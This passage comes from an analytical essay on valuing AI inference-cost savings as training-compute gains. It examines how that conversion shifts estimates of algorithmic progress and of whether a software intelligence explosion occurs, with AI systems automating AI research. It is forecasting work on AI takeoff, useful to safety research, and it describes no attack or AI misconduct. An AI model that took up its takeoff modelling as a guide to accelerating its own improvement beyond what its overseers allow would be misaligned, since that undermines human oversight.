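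*GATE* (2025), an economic growth model of AI automation, includes a conversion of this kind. It applies an "inference multiplier" to the compute that determines a model's capability, which depends on the slope of the trade-off between training and inference. With more inference, a model can then automate tasks that would otherwise need a larger model, although those tasks remain expensive to automate at scale.

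In *GATE*, inference compute also runs more AI systems, and a developer can't use the same saved compute both for that and for longer reasoning. If a model needs a tenth as much compute to run and the developer uses it for twice as many tasks, each task gets only five times as much work. At a rate of 1.5, this lowers the training gain from 4.6× to 2.9×.

### Reinvesting a saving or buying it with training

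The formula values a saving by the extra performance it makes possible. An analyst could instead ask how much more training the developer would have needed to get the same saving without the new software. For overtraining, Villalobos and Atkinson found that 1.2 OOM of extra training saves 0.7 OOM of inference. By this measure, a fivefold saving is worth about a 16-fold increase in training compute. If the developer instead uses the saving to generate more samples, at a rate of 1.45 OOM of inference per OOM of training, it is worth only about a threefold increase.

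The two valuations use different parts of the equal-performance curves. Reinvestment uses the saving to reach a higher curve, and the valuation is based on how much training would reach that curve with the original amount of inference. Replacement stays on the existing curve and moves towards less inference, where the curve flattens and each further saving takes more training. For very small savings, the slope barely changes, so the two valuations nearly agree.

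The corrected Chinchilla law shows the same divergence within a single technique. Take a model half the size that would minimise its training compute, where the exchange rate is about 1.27. Better serving software then makes each token cheaper without affecting training. The developer can reinvest the saving by training a larger model with the same training compute and running it at the old cost per token. The replacement value is the extra training that would have shrunk the original model enough to give the same saving:

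| Runtime saving | Value if reinvested | Formula with a rate of 1.27 | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.07× | 1.08× | 1.09× |
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.7× | 3.6× |
| 3× | 1.4× | 2.4× | about 95× |

The choice of valuation hardly matters for a 1.1× saving, but it changes the result by a factor of almost 70 for a 3× saving. Reinvestment stops helping at a saving of about 2.25×, when the larger model reaches the best size for its training budget. The replacement value becomes infinite at about 3.4×, when the smaller model reaches the minimum size for its loss.

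The replacement value also depends on how the developer would otherwise have obtained the saving. Ord gives an example from reinforcement learning. If OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, total training compute may have risen only from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. In return, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same performance. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

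The next table compares these costs with what each saving is worth if the developer reinvests it at a rate of 1.5:

| Way of obtaining the saving | Runtime saving | Training compute needed | Value if reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× more reinforcement learning, starting at 1% of pretraining | 3× | 1.09× | 2.1× |
| 10× more reinforcement learning, starting equal to pretraining | 3× | 5.5× | 2.1× |
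| Pruning large image classifiers | 10× | 5× | 4.6× |
| Overtraining from the compute-optimal size | 5× | 16× | 2.9× |

The same threefold saving has a replacement value of 1.09× in one row and 5.5× in another, even though it is equally useful to someone running the model. The reinvestment value is the relevant one for claims about what AI systems can do. The replacement value measures the extra training compute a developer avoids using, and only if the developer would otherwise have used it. Few developers would multiply their training compute by 16 to make inference five times cheaper, so crediting new software with a 16-fold training gain would be misleading.

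### Savings that exceed the span

A constant exchange rate also assumes that inference can keep replacing training for as long as savings continue. Five years of threefold savings make inference 243 times cheaper, or 2.4 OOM. Most measured trade-offs end before that:

| Trade-off | Span in inference compute | Years of 3× savings that fit | Training gain at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, strong play | 1.1 OOM | 2.3 | 40× |
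| Programming, ten submissions | 1.45 OOM | 3.0 | 10× |
| Hex, weak play | 1.6 OOM | 3.4 | 10× |
| Programming, unlimited submissions | 6 OOM | 12.6 | 1,000× |

For programming with ten submissions, the formula would convert the five-year saving into a 44× training gain. However, the measured gain levels off at 10× after three years, and savings in the fourth and fifth years only reduce the runtime compute needed for the same answers. The last row is the exception, but Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in it.

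The rate can also worsen well before the span ends. Suppose it is 1 for the first OOM of extra inference, 2 for the second and 4 for the third. The training gains are then 1, 0.5 and 0.25 OOM, so a thousandfold saving is equivalent to 1.75 OOM of training compute, or 56×. Applying the starting rate throughout would give 1,000×. An analyst with several years of data should therefore convert each year's saving at that year's rate and multiply the results.

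Better models may let developers keep reinvesting for longer. Villalobos and Atkinson expected spans to stay constant as systems grow if the systems are far from perfect performance, and to shrink as they approach it. If the span stays constant, next year's model could have its own 1.45 OOM. Villalobos and Atkinson also expected combinations of techniques to give spans of 2 to 3 OOM, enough for five years of savings if the developer hasn't already used some of that range.

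Developers have already used some of this span, though. The best models already reason at length, and Gundlach and colleagues found that running them on a benchmark became more expensive each year. Higher spending uses up the span just as cheaper inference does. If inference becomes three times cheaper each year and the developer also triples its spending per task, the work per task grows ninefold each year. A span of 1.45 OOM then lasts a year and a half instead of three years.

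### Counting the same progress twice

Suppose better algorithms cut both the training compute and the inference compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three over one year. At an exchange rate of 1.5, the runtime saving converts to a training gain of 2.1×. Multiplying this by the direct training gain of 3× gives 6.2× for the year, but that counts some progress twice.

The overlap arises because better training methods also make models smaller. Roberts and colleagues note that, under the Chinchilla law, the best model size grows roughly as the square root of training compute. A developer that needs three times less training compute for the same performance can therefore also use a model about 1.7 times smaller. Each token then takes about 1.7 times less compute to generate, even if nobody has improved how models run.

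A developer that spends one dollar per question makes the correction easier to follow:

1. With the old methods, a model with three times the training compute would be 1.7 times larger and cost $1.73 per question.
2. The new methods reach that performance with the original training compute, at a third of the running cost, which is 58 cents.
3. The developer can still spend its dollar, which pays for 1.7 times as much work per question.
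4. At a rate of 1.5, this extra work is worth 1.44 times the training compute, and 3 × 1.44 ≈ 4.3.

The combined gain is therefore 4.3×. The 6.2× figure is how much training the old methods would need if the cost per question couldn't rise above one dollar. Estimates of effective training compute don't include that limit. They compare ordinary models, which become more expensive to run as they grow.

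| Exchange rate | Product of both gains | Combined gain after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 14.8× | 6.7× |
| 1.18 | 7.6× | 4.8× |
| 1.5 | 6.2× | 4.3× |
| 2 | 5.2× | 3.9× |

Removing the overlap also makes the result less sensitive to the exchange rate, because less of the saving is left to convert. The result still depends on the size of the saving. At an exchange rate of 1.5, runtime savings of 2× to 5× a year give a combined gain of 3.3× to 6.1×. If the yearly saving were only 1.7×, the training gain would account for all of it, and the combined gain would be 3×.

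Reinforcement learning creates another overlap. If half of all training compute goes to generating answers, cutting the compute per answer to a third reduces total training compute by a factor of 1.5. An estimate of training progress that compares total training compute before and after already includes this gain, so adding it again would count it twice.

If an analyst can identify a saving made on a finished model, such as one from quantization or better request scheduling, they can convert it in full. The correction is for price trends, which combine the effects of smaller models and better software, because analysts usually can't tell how much each contributed.

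### How developers would divide their compute

The exchange rates so far come from experiments or public test scores. How a developer divides its own compute between training and inference might provide another estimate. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), by Ege Erdil, started from an apparent coincidence: on a rough count, OpenAI used about as much compute for a year of inference as for training a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model at the time took around 10 trillion tokens, each of which required about three times as much compute as a token of inference.

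Erdil argued that we should expect this balance if each kind of compute can replace the other. Suppose a company uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference, and the exchange rate is 1. It can then use ten times more training compute and ten times less inference compute for the same performance, which reduces its total from 101 to 20 zettaFLOP. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal.

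An equal split is not best at other exchange rates. At a rate of 2, a company with 150 zettaFLOP for each purpose could increase training by 0.1 OOM and reduce inference by 0.2 OOM. This would keep performance the same and lower the total from 300 to about 283 zettaFLOP. If the company instead started with 200 zettaFLOP for training and 100 for inference, the same change would raise the total to about 315. That starting split is optimal because no change that preserves performance would lower the total.

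The general rule follows from a small change in training compute. Write T for training compute and I for inference compute over the model's lifetime. Increasing training by a small fraction x adds xT, and at equal performance it saves exI of inference. At the optimum, the cost and the saving are equal:

T = eI, or e = T/I

The optimal share of compute is e/(1 + e) for training and 1/(1 + e) for inference. Sardana and colleagues' model of overtraining leads to the same condition, but Erdil applies it to trade-offs in general. The exchange rate only has to hold near the developer's current choice, not over several orders of magnitude, so the argument is more robust than the example with a tenfold change might suggest.

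When a developer splits its spending optimally between training and inference, then, we can infer the local exchange rate from that split, and the conversion formula becomes G = s^(I/T). As a rough example, inference accounted for 60% of machine-learning compute in Google's data centres during three sample weeks between 2019 and 2021, according to a source that Villalobos and Atkinson cite. If that split had been optimal, the exchange rate would have been 0.67. But the figure covers all of Google's machine learning, so we can't use it to find the rate for any one model.

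### Spending shares as weights

Spending shares also give the value of a saving in total compute. Suppose a developer multiplied both its training and inference compute by h. At a constant exchange rate, this would improve performance as much as a runtime saving of s when:

h = s^(1/(1 + e)) = s^(inference share)

The table gives both values for a threefold saving, assuming that the developer's split is optimal:

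| Inference share of compute | Implied exchange rate | Equivalent increase in training alone | Equivalent increase in all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 50% | 1 | 3× | 1.7× |
| 60% | 0.67 | 5.2× | 1.9× |
| 80% | 0.25 | 81× | 2.4× |

The value in training compute becomes implausibly large when inference dominates spending. The developer then has little to gain from more training, so matching a modest runtime saving through training alone would take an enormous increase. The 81× figure also assumes that a rate of 0.25 holds for almost 2 orders of magnitude of training. The value in total compute stays below 3×, because cheaper inference can't reduce total spending by a larger factor than it reduces inference spending.

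Counting total compute also avoids counting the overlap between training progress and runtime savings twice. If the training and inference compute needed for a given performance both fall threefold, the total falls threefold, whether the improvement comes from smaller models or better serving software. If they fall at different rates, the analyst can weight each reduction by the share of spending that goes to training or inference. The result is a gain in total compute, so it would be wrong to label it a gain in training compute.

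There are several reasons to be cautious about reading an exchange rate from a company's spending:

- **The trade-off may have ended.** Erdil considered this the most plausible way for his conclusion to fail. If a company has already used every method of reducing inference compute, inference may still dominate its spending. The split then reflects demand for the model and says nothing about the exchange rate.
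- **The developer may have misjudged demand.** It chooses a model's size and training before it knows how many people will use it. A surprisingly popular model will have too much inference compute for its training, and a failed one too little.
- **Equal FLOP may not cost the same.** Memory bandwidth can make inference more expensive per FLOP, while compute that a company buys later may be cheaper. The shares should therefore measure costs, with future costs discounted to the date of training.
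- **Someone else may pay for inference.** A company that releases an open-weight model doesn't bear most of the running costs and has less reason to minimise them.

Inferring the exchange rate from a developer's split can also make the conversion badly wrong, because choosing the wrong split wastes little compute. In Erdil's example with an exchange rate of 2, dividing compute equally takes only about 6% more compute than the optimum. Someone who inferred the exchange rate from that equal split would get 1 instead of 2, and would value a tenfold saving at 10 times the training compute instead of the correct 3.2 times.

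This also limits what we can infer from current spending. Ord says that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, which would imply an exchange rate below 1 if they were at the optimum, but several of the measured rates are above 1. The developers may have reached the end of some trade-offs, or their users' tasks may differ from the measured ones, and total spending isn't enough to tell which.

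### Savings that a developer can't reinvest

A runtime saving adds to capability only if the model can use the extra compute. Epoch AI points out that before reinforcement learning, no amount of test-time compute would have let models complete some tasks, including many from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In *GATE*, too, a task can be too complex for a model however long the model runs. In such cases the exchange rate is infinite, and even a thousandfold saving gives a training gain of 1.

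Most companies will have some tasks that benefit from longer thinking and others that don't. Suppose a company divides its inference compute equally between these two groups, and more training would improve both by the same amount. Suppose also that the exchange rate for the first group is 1.5, and that more inference doesn't improve the second. The combined rate is 3, so a tenfold saving is worth a 2.2× increase in training compute if each group keeps its own budget.

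The company could do better by moving the unused saving to the tasks that benefit. The second group now needs only a tenth of its old budget, so the first group's budget can grow to 1.9 times its old size. Since inference is ten times cheaper, that pays for 19 times as much work, which raises the training gain to 2.7×. This is still well below the 4.6× the company would get if all its tasks benefited.

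The value of a saving also depends on its source. If each token becomes cheaper, the same model can write more tokens on the same budget. But a newer model that reaches the old score with fewer tokens may gain nothing from returning to the old length. A tester can check this by running the new model with the old token budget. If its score doesn't rise, the saving makes the answer cheaper but has no further value as inference scaling.

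Some savings can allow more attempts but not a longer chain of thought in the same time. For example, handling many requests at once uses chips more efficiently but doesn't speed up any single answer. A developer that needs an answer within a minute could use the saving to run more attempts in parallel, so the exchange rate for sampling would apply.

A developer can use the money saved on inference to train its next model. If it spent equal amounts on training and inference, making inference ten times cheaper would free enough compute to increase training by a factor of 1.9. But the next model's training total will already include this extra physical compute, so adding it as a gain in effective training compute would count the saving twice.

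## How progress estimates and takeoff models count runtime savings

Before adding a converted runtime saving to an estimate of algorithmic progress, an analyst has to check whether the estimate already includes it. Some published estimates leave runtime savings out. Others attribute gains from heavier use of inference to better training, or count cheaper inference as extra AI workers. How runtime savings are counted matters most for models of AI takeoff, which estimate how quickly AI would improve once AI systems did AI research.

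### Estimates that count only training compute

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell by about 3× a year between 2012 and 2023. This estimate excludes runtime savings on a finished model.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues raised the estimate to 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50× across model families. Other methods in the study gave 10× and 20×. The newer data include some gains from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, but the estimate is still expressed in training compute.

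Epoch AI's newsletter estimates progress at about 10× a year for all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It treats progress in inference as a separate subject, so an analyst can add a runtime saving to this figure, but only after removing the part of the saving that comes from better training methods making models smaller.

How much to remove from the runtime saving depends on the method. Under the Chinchilla law, a training gain shrinks a model by roughly the square root of the gain. Epoch gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from the larger BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute (not counting the compute for training BERT itself). Training compute fell about 33-fold, so the square-root rule predicts a model 5.8 times smaller. DistilBERT is only 1.7 times smaller, so using the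 rule here would remove too much from the runtime saving.

Training gains can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, reports the experiment in which the Transformer's advantage grew with training compute. As Epoch AI describes the results, the total gain at 10²³ FLOP would be over 20,000×, or about 2.2× a year. Most of it came from switching to the Transformer and to Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters, both of which are worth more at larger scales. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure rests on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude (OOM).

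This experiment also leaves out runtime savings, although moving to Chinchilla's ratio made models smaller and cheaper to run. The dependence on scale creates another problem for the conversion. A developer that triples its physical training compute benefits from the larger scale, including a bigger advantage from the Transformer. If a runtime saving converts to a threefold training gain, the developer's "effective" compute triples, but it is still training at the old scale, and nothing suggests that it gets the extra gains from scale.

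### The catch-up estimate of 60× a year

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the study fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. The lines give a weighted average of about 60× a year and a median of 16×. The study's overall guess for the following year is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

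Training compute is a poor measure of total compute over these years, because many later models reason at length and most earlier ones don't. Suppose a reasoning model reaches an old score with a tenth of the training compute and ten times the inference compute. The method records a tenfold gain. At an exchange rate of 1, the extra inference accounts for the whole gain, so there has been no progress. At a rate of 1.5, the extra inference accounts for a factor of 4.6, and progress accounts for the remaining factor of 2.2.

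An estimate like this may already include runtime savings. Suppose that over a year the training compute needed for a given score falls 16×, while models write ten times as many tokens and each token takes a third as much compute. Inference compute per task then rises 3.3×. If 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute are worth one of training compute, this rise explains a factor of 2.2 and leaves 7.2× of progress. The 7.2× already includes the threefold saving per token, which offset about half of the tenfold increase in tokens, measured in orders of magnitude. Multiplying the 16× by 2.1, the converted value of the threefold saving, would instead give 33×.

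Correcting the estimate would require token counts for every model in it. Without them, MIRI's figure is still useful for the narrower question of how soon a developer that has little training compute but can afford the inference could match today's models.

### Training and runtime efficiency as separate quantities

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate training and runtime efficiency separately and conclude that each doubles about every six months, or 4× a year. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress driven by better software alone, with the amount of hardware held constant.

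The six months is a compromise between two estimates:

| Measure | Doubling time | Gain per year | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency of language models | 8 months | 2.8× | Leaves out post-training |
| Tokens per dollar at equal performance | 3.6 months | 10× | Includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins |

Eth and Davidson believed that software caused most of the fall in prices, so they took a middle value and applied it to both kinds of efficiency. The central estimate from later price data is somewhat slower, at 3× a year, or a doubling every 7.6 months.

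Eth and Davidson explain in their notes why training and runtime efficiency should improve at similar rates. By the square-root rule, a method that makes models Z times smaller makes them Z times more efficient to run and Z² times more efficient to train. If all progress came from such methods, training efficiency would double twice as often as runtime efficiency. But some methods, such as quantization, improve only runtime efficiency, and others improve both equally. Eth and Davidson expect these differences to roughly cancel, as they did for OpenAI's image classifiers.

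In another note, Eth and Davidson warn against adding the gains together. A developer can use better training methods to build a cheaper model or a more capable one, but can't use the whole improvement for both. This is the overlap between smaller models and runtime savings, which they don't quantify. They conclude only that software must be improving at least as fast as either kind of efficiency, and probably much faster, because new capabilities matter more than lower costs.

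### Why a returns parameter of 1 matters

Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback loop with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the system's software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two systems. The next doubling needs more papers, because researchers find the easy improvements first, but two systems now share the work:

| Doubling | Papers needed, slow case | Time | Papers needed, fast case | Time |
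|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

The number of systems doubles at each step. If the number of papers needed more than doubles, each step takes longer than the last and progress fizzles out. If it grows by less than that, each step is faster than the last. In the fast case, the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Real software has limits, so actual progress would slow before then.

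The returns parameter, r, is the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort. It is about 0.63 in the slow case and 1.7 in the fast case. Progress stays exponential when r is exactly 1.

The results of this toy model depend entirely on runtime savings, which let more systems run. The systems themselves never get better at research. The main evidence on r, however, concerns training. Epoch found that the training efficiency of image classifiers doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that an r above 1 for training efficiency is not strictly necessary for an explosion. They raise the estimate by up to a factor of two for post-training and faster thinking, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities, which gives an r of about 1 to 4. Allowing for constant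 hardware reduces this to about 0.5 to 2.

Many analysts nevertheless measure software in training compute and compare the resulting r with 1. Under that convention, counting runtime savings can change the forecast. Take the earlier illustration, in which training and inference each become three times cheaper a year and the exchange rate is 1.5. Suppose cumulative research effort doubles 1.98 times a year, so that r is 0.8 for training efficiency alone:

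| What counts as progress | Yearly gain | Doublings per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency only | 3× | 1.58 | 0.80 |
| Runtime savings included, overlap removed | 4.3× | 2.11 | 1.07 |
| Runtime savings included, overlap counted twice | 6.2× | 2.64 | 1.33 |

The same research and technical progress imply a fizzle in the first row and an explosion in the other two. Including runtime savings moves any r between 0.75 and 1 across the threshold if the overlap is removed, and any r between 0.6 and 1 if the overlap is counted twice. Estimates of r often fall within these ranges, so including runtime savings often changes the predicted outcome.

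Crossing the threshold by a little doesn't change progress suddenly, though. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, multiply the doubling time by this factor each time software doubles:

2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. At the median of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. If r stayed constant, the doubling time after ten doublings would be 68% longer at an r of 0.8, 12% shorter at 1.07 and 41% shorter at 1.33. The double-counted figure therefore gives a noticeably faster takeoff, while the corrected one gives close to steady exponential growth.

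Uncertainty about training progress affects r even more than including runtime savings does. Epoch AI points out that some estimates of r assume training efficiency improves 3× a year, when the true figure may be nearer 10×. It expects the correction to raise r several-fold. But because r compares numbers of doublings, the increase would be a factor of 2.1 if research effort is unchanged, compared with 1.33 from including runtime savings. However, Epoch also notes that takeoff models count gains from scaling up training compute as the result of researchers' work, which would make r too high.

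### Davidson and Houlden's measure of software

The threshold of 1 applies only if doubling software also doubles research labour. That is true of runtime efficiency in the toy model, where twice the efficiency means twice as many systems, but it may not be true of training efficiency. If each doubling of training efficiency is worth k doublings of labour, progress accelerates when k × r is above 1, so an r of 0.8 is enough for an explosion if k is above 1.25.

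Davidson and Houlden measure software progress by how many copies of an AI system the same compute can run. Software doubles when that number doubles, or when another improvement is equally useful for research. Their measure covers algorithms, data, fine-tuning, inference-time techniques such as those behind o1, and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps). It therefore combines runtime savings with other software gains, but it converts training gains into copies rather than cheaper inference into training compute.

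They start from the estimate for image classifiers and adjust it in five steps:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency of image classifiers | 1.4 |
| Convert training efficiency into copies (×2) | 2.8 |
| Add gains from post-training (×1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Hardware stays at one scale, so researchers can't pick the easy gains at each new scale (×9/16) | 1.7 |
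| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Their median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1. In their simulations, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates fit into one year about 60% of the time, and ten years do about 20% of the time. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

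The second step contains an implicit exchange rate. Davidson and Houlden reason that doubling training efficiency has two effects. A developer can train a model with twice the effective compute, which gives N doublings of output per FLOP of inference. The new model is also smaller than an ordinary model of the same quality by a factor of √2, which adds another half a doubling. The total is N + 0.5 doublings.

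N means the same thing as the exchange rate. If ten times the training compute replaces 10^N times the inference compute, the better-trained model can do 10^N times as much work with the same inference budget. Davidson and Houlden cite small machine-learning experiments that suggest a total of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. These totals imply exchange rates of 1.2 and 2. The lower rate is almost exactly the one Jones measured in Hex. Davidson and Houlden settle on a total of 2, which implies a rate of 1.5.

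The next table replaces that rate with others and keeps the remaining adjustments in proportion:

| Exchange rate | Doublings of copies per doubling of training efficiency | Median r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (Hex, strong play) | 1.19 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.18 (Hex, all levels of play) | 1.68 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 (Davidson and Houlden) | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 (programming, unlimited submissions) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

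The measured exchange rates are enough to move the median from well below the threshold to well above it, the opposite of their earlier effect. A higher exchange rate lowers r when the unit is training compute, because a runtime saving is then worth less, but raises r when the unit is copies, because a training gain is then worth more. Both effects follow from the same curve, since the harder it is for inference to replace training, the more copies it takes to make up for a worse model. Copies are the more suitable unit for a feedback loop that depends on research labour.

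On constant hardware, a tenth as many copies of a model can run if each writes ten times as many tokens. Only the benefit of longer reasoning that exceeds the loss from running fewer copies belongs in r. The post-training step is a rough judgement and doesn't explicitly subtract this loss.

Davidson and Houlden also mix units when measuring how far software is from its limits. They estimate the distance at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of training efficiency, with a median of 11. Eleven orders of magnitude is about 37 doublings of training efficiency, or 73 doublings of copies at their own ratio of two to one. Their model converts the distance at four doublings a year for 11 years, which gives 44 doublings instead of 73, so in this respect their simulations probably slow down too early.

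In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden avoid the conversion by counting only runtime efficiency. By the Chinchilla argument, methods that cut training compute by a factor of four cut inference compute by a factor of two to four, so they reduce their initial estimate of 1.4 to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for quantization, pruning, distillation, better caching and the use of smaller models for easier tasks. This range is a useful check because it doesn't depend on an exchange rate between runtime savings and training compute. But it leaves out the later reductions for constant hardware and worsening returns, which cut the main estimate by 70%. A similar cut would put the whole range below 1.

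### Copies, speed and quality

A takeoff model can also keep the two kinds of progress apart and let each affect research directly. Epoch AI provides a simple formula for this in an article on what it calls the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI. A company can train one model and then run any number of copies, so it can justify far more training than anyone could give a single person. The formula follows from two assumptions:

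1. With the same model, twice the inference compute gives twice the output, because the company can run twice as many copies.
2. One OOM of training compute can replace c OOM of inference compute at equal output.

If T is training compute and I is inference compute, output must then be proportional to:

I × T^c

The parameter c is again the exchange rate, and Epoch's earlier work suggests a value of about 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling only the number of copies doubles output. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1 + c). If c is 1, output quadruples, because the company has twice as many copies and each is twice as productive. In an economy where AI systems make computer chips and all the chips go back into AI, growth would accelerate.

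Epoch developed the formula for physical compute, but it extends to software. If the training compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of a and the inference compute by a factor of b, output rises by a factor of b × a^c, where c is the exchange rate. If a and b are both 3 per year and the exchange rate is 1.5, output rises about 16-fold a year. The calculation needs no correction for overlap, because b already includes any saving from smaller models and the exchange rate applies only to a.

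This result also shows how much the usual threshold can mislead. The research that gave an r of 0.8 for training efficiency gives an r of 2.0 for output, because each doubling of both efficiencies is worth 2.5 doublings of research labour. Converting runtime savings into training compute gave only 1.07. The 2.0 isn't a forecast, because it doesn't account for constant hardware or worsening returns, but it is the value that should be compared with 1 before adjusting for them.

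The assumption that output grows in proportion to the number of copies is generous for research. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labour has diminishing returns and that faster researchers help more than additional ones, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. In their model, having 30 times as many AI researchers speeds up software progress 2.8-fold, while making each one think 30 times faster speeds it up 5.5-fold. By the same formulas, a tenfold runtime saving would speed up progress 3.2-fold if it went entirely into speed and 2.0-fold if it went entirely into copies, which is the only option when the saving comes from software that serves many requests at once.

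Epoch's formula is also limited by the span of the trade-off between training and inference. Epoch answers that a developer who scales up both together never needs to trade one for the other over a long range, so increasing returns last until further training no longer improves performance on the task. This defence is weaker for software improvements, because training and runtime efficiency may not improve together.

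More training efficiency also buys quality, which the number of copies alone can't describe. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests how a developer might divide each tenfold increase in effective compute once AI systems match top human experts:

- three times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals, such as going from 2,000th best to 100th best

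Six orders of magnitude (OOM) would then give about 1,000 times as many copies, 4 times the speed and 8 OOM of improvement in rank. Greenblatt prefers to measure quality in standard deviations, at about 1.2 per OOM, because he thinks rank understates progress beyond the human range. He bases this partly on exam results, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 and had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. He calls the exercise speculative and says the division is only one possible choice.

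More copies and faster speed together increase the quantity of labour 3.75-fold, or 0.57 OOM. A tenfold training gain is worth as much as running 100 times as many copies, according to Davidson and Houlden's ratio. If both estimates are right, the improvement in quality is worth about 27 times as many copies. Most of the value of a training gain would then come from quality, which is the most speculative part of the estimate.

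Greenblatt's division does not match what a developer gains from a saving on a finished model. Suppose better serving software makes inference ten times cheaper. The developer can run ten times as many copies of the same quality, or run fewer copies that each reason for longer, which improves quality only on tasks where longer reasoning helps. Converted at a rate of 1.5, the saving equals a 4.6-fold increase in effective training compute. Greenblatt's division would count that increase as only 2.1 times as many copies and 1.2 times the speed, plus a sevenfold improvement in rank.

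### The case for one unit and the case for two

A single unit keeps a takeoff model simple enough to compare with data. One value of r summarises how research effort becomes better software, and analysts can estimate it from past progress. They can also compare software with hardware by measuring both in training compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute for AI development has recently grown about 10× a year, with software contributing half of that growth in orders of magnitude, so they can express an explosion as years of progress at the recent rate. A model with separate terms for copies, speed and quality needs more parameters, and researchers have little data on any of them.

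Measuring software progress in training compute also accounts for abilities that no number of weaker systems could match. A takeoff model that measured software only in copies would have to give such an ability infinite value, while on an effective-compute scale it is a finite increase.

Timing is one reason to measure runtime savings separately from training compute. A developer can use better serving software on its current models straight away, but must train a new model to benefit from better training methods. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. It concludes that retraining would make acceleration take only about 20% longer, but that an explosion within ten months is unlikely unless training times fall beforehand or gains from runtime efficiency and post-training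 are large. A takeoff model that had already converted runtime savings into training compute couldn't represent the exception for runtime gains.

Measuring runtime savings and training compute in separate units also reduces the error from an uncertain exchange rate between them. A tenfold runtime saving lets a developer run ten times as many copies whatever the rate is, but converting it into training compute gives anything from 3.2× to 28×. A modeller who keeps the two separate still needs the rate to value better training, but uses it only once, and avoids converting a runtime saving into training compute and then back into research labour.

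Some models already take intermediate approaches. *GATE* includes the trade-off explicitly through its inference multiplier. The weighted average in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is less suitable because an average of yearly gains never exceeds the largest of them, so it can't reflect how more copies and better models multiply each other's output.

None of these choices makes up for the lack of direct evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes disagreement among experts largely to flawed data and models. An AI company could produce the most useful figures for a takeoff model with two units by running ten times as many copies of its automated researchers in one trial, using better-trained ones in another, and measuring how much faster each group improved its software.
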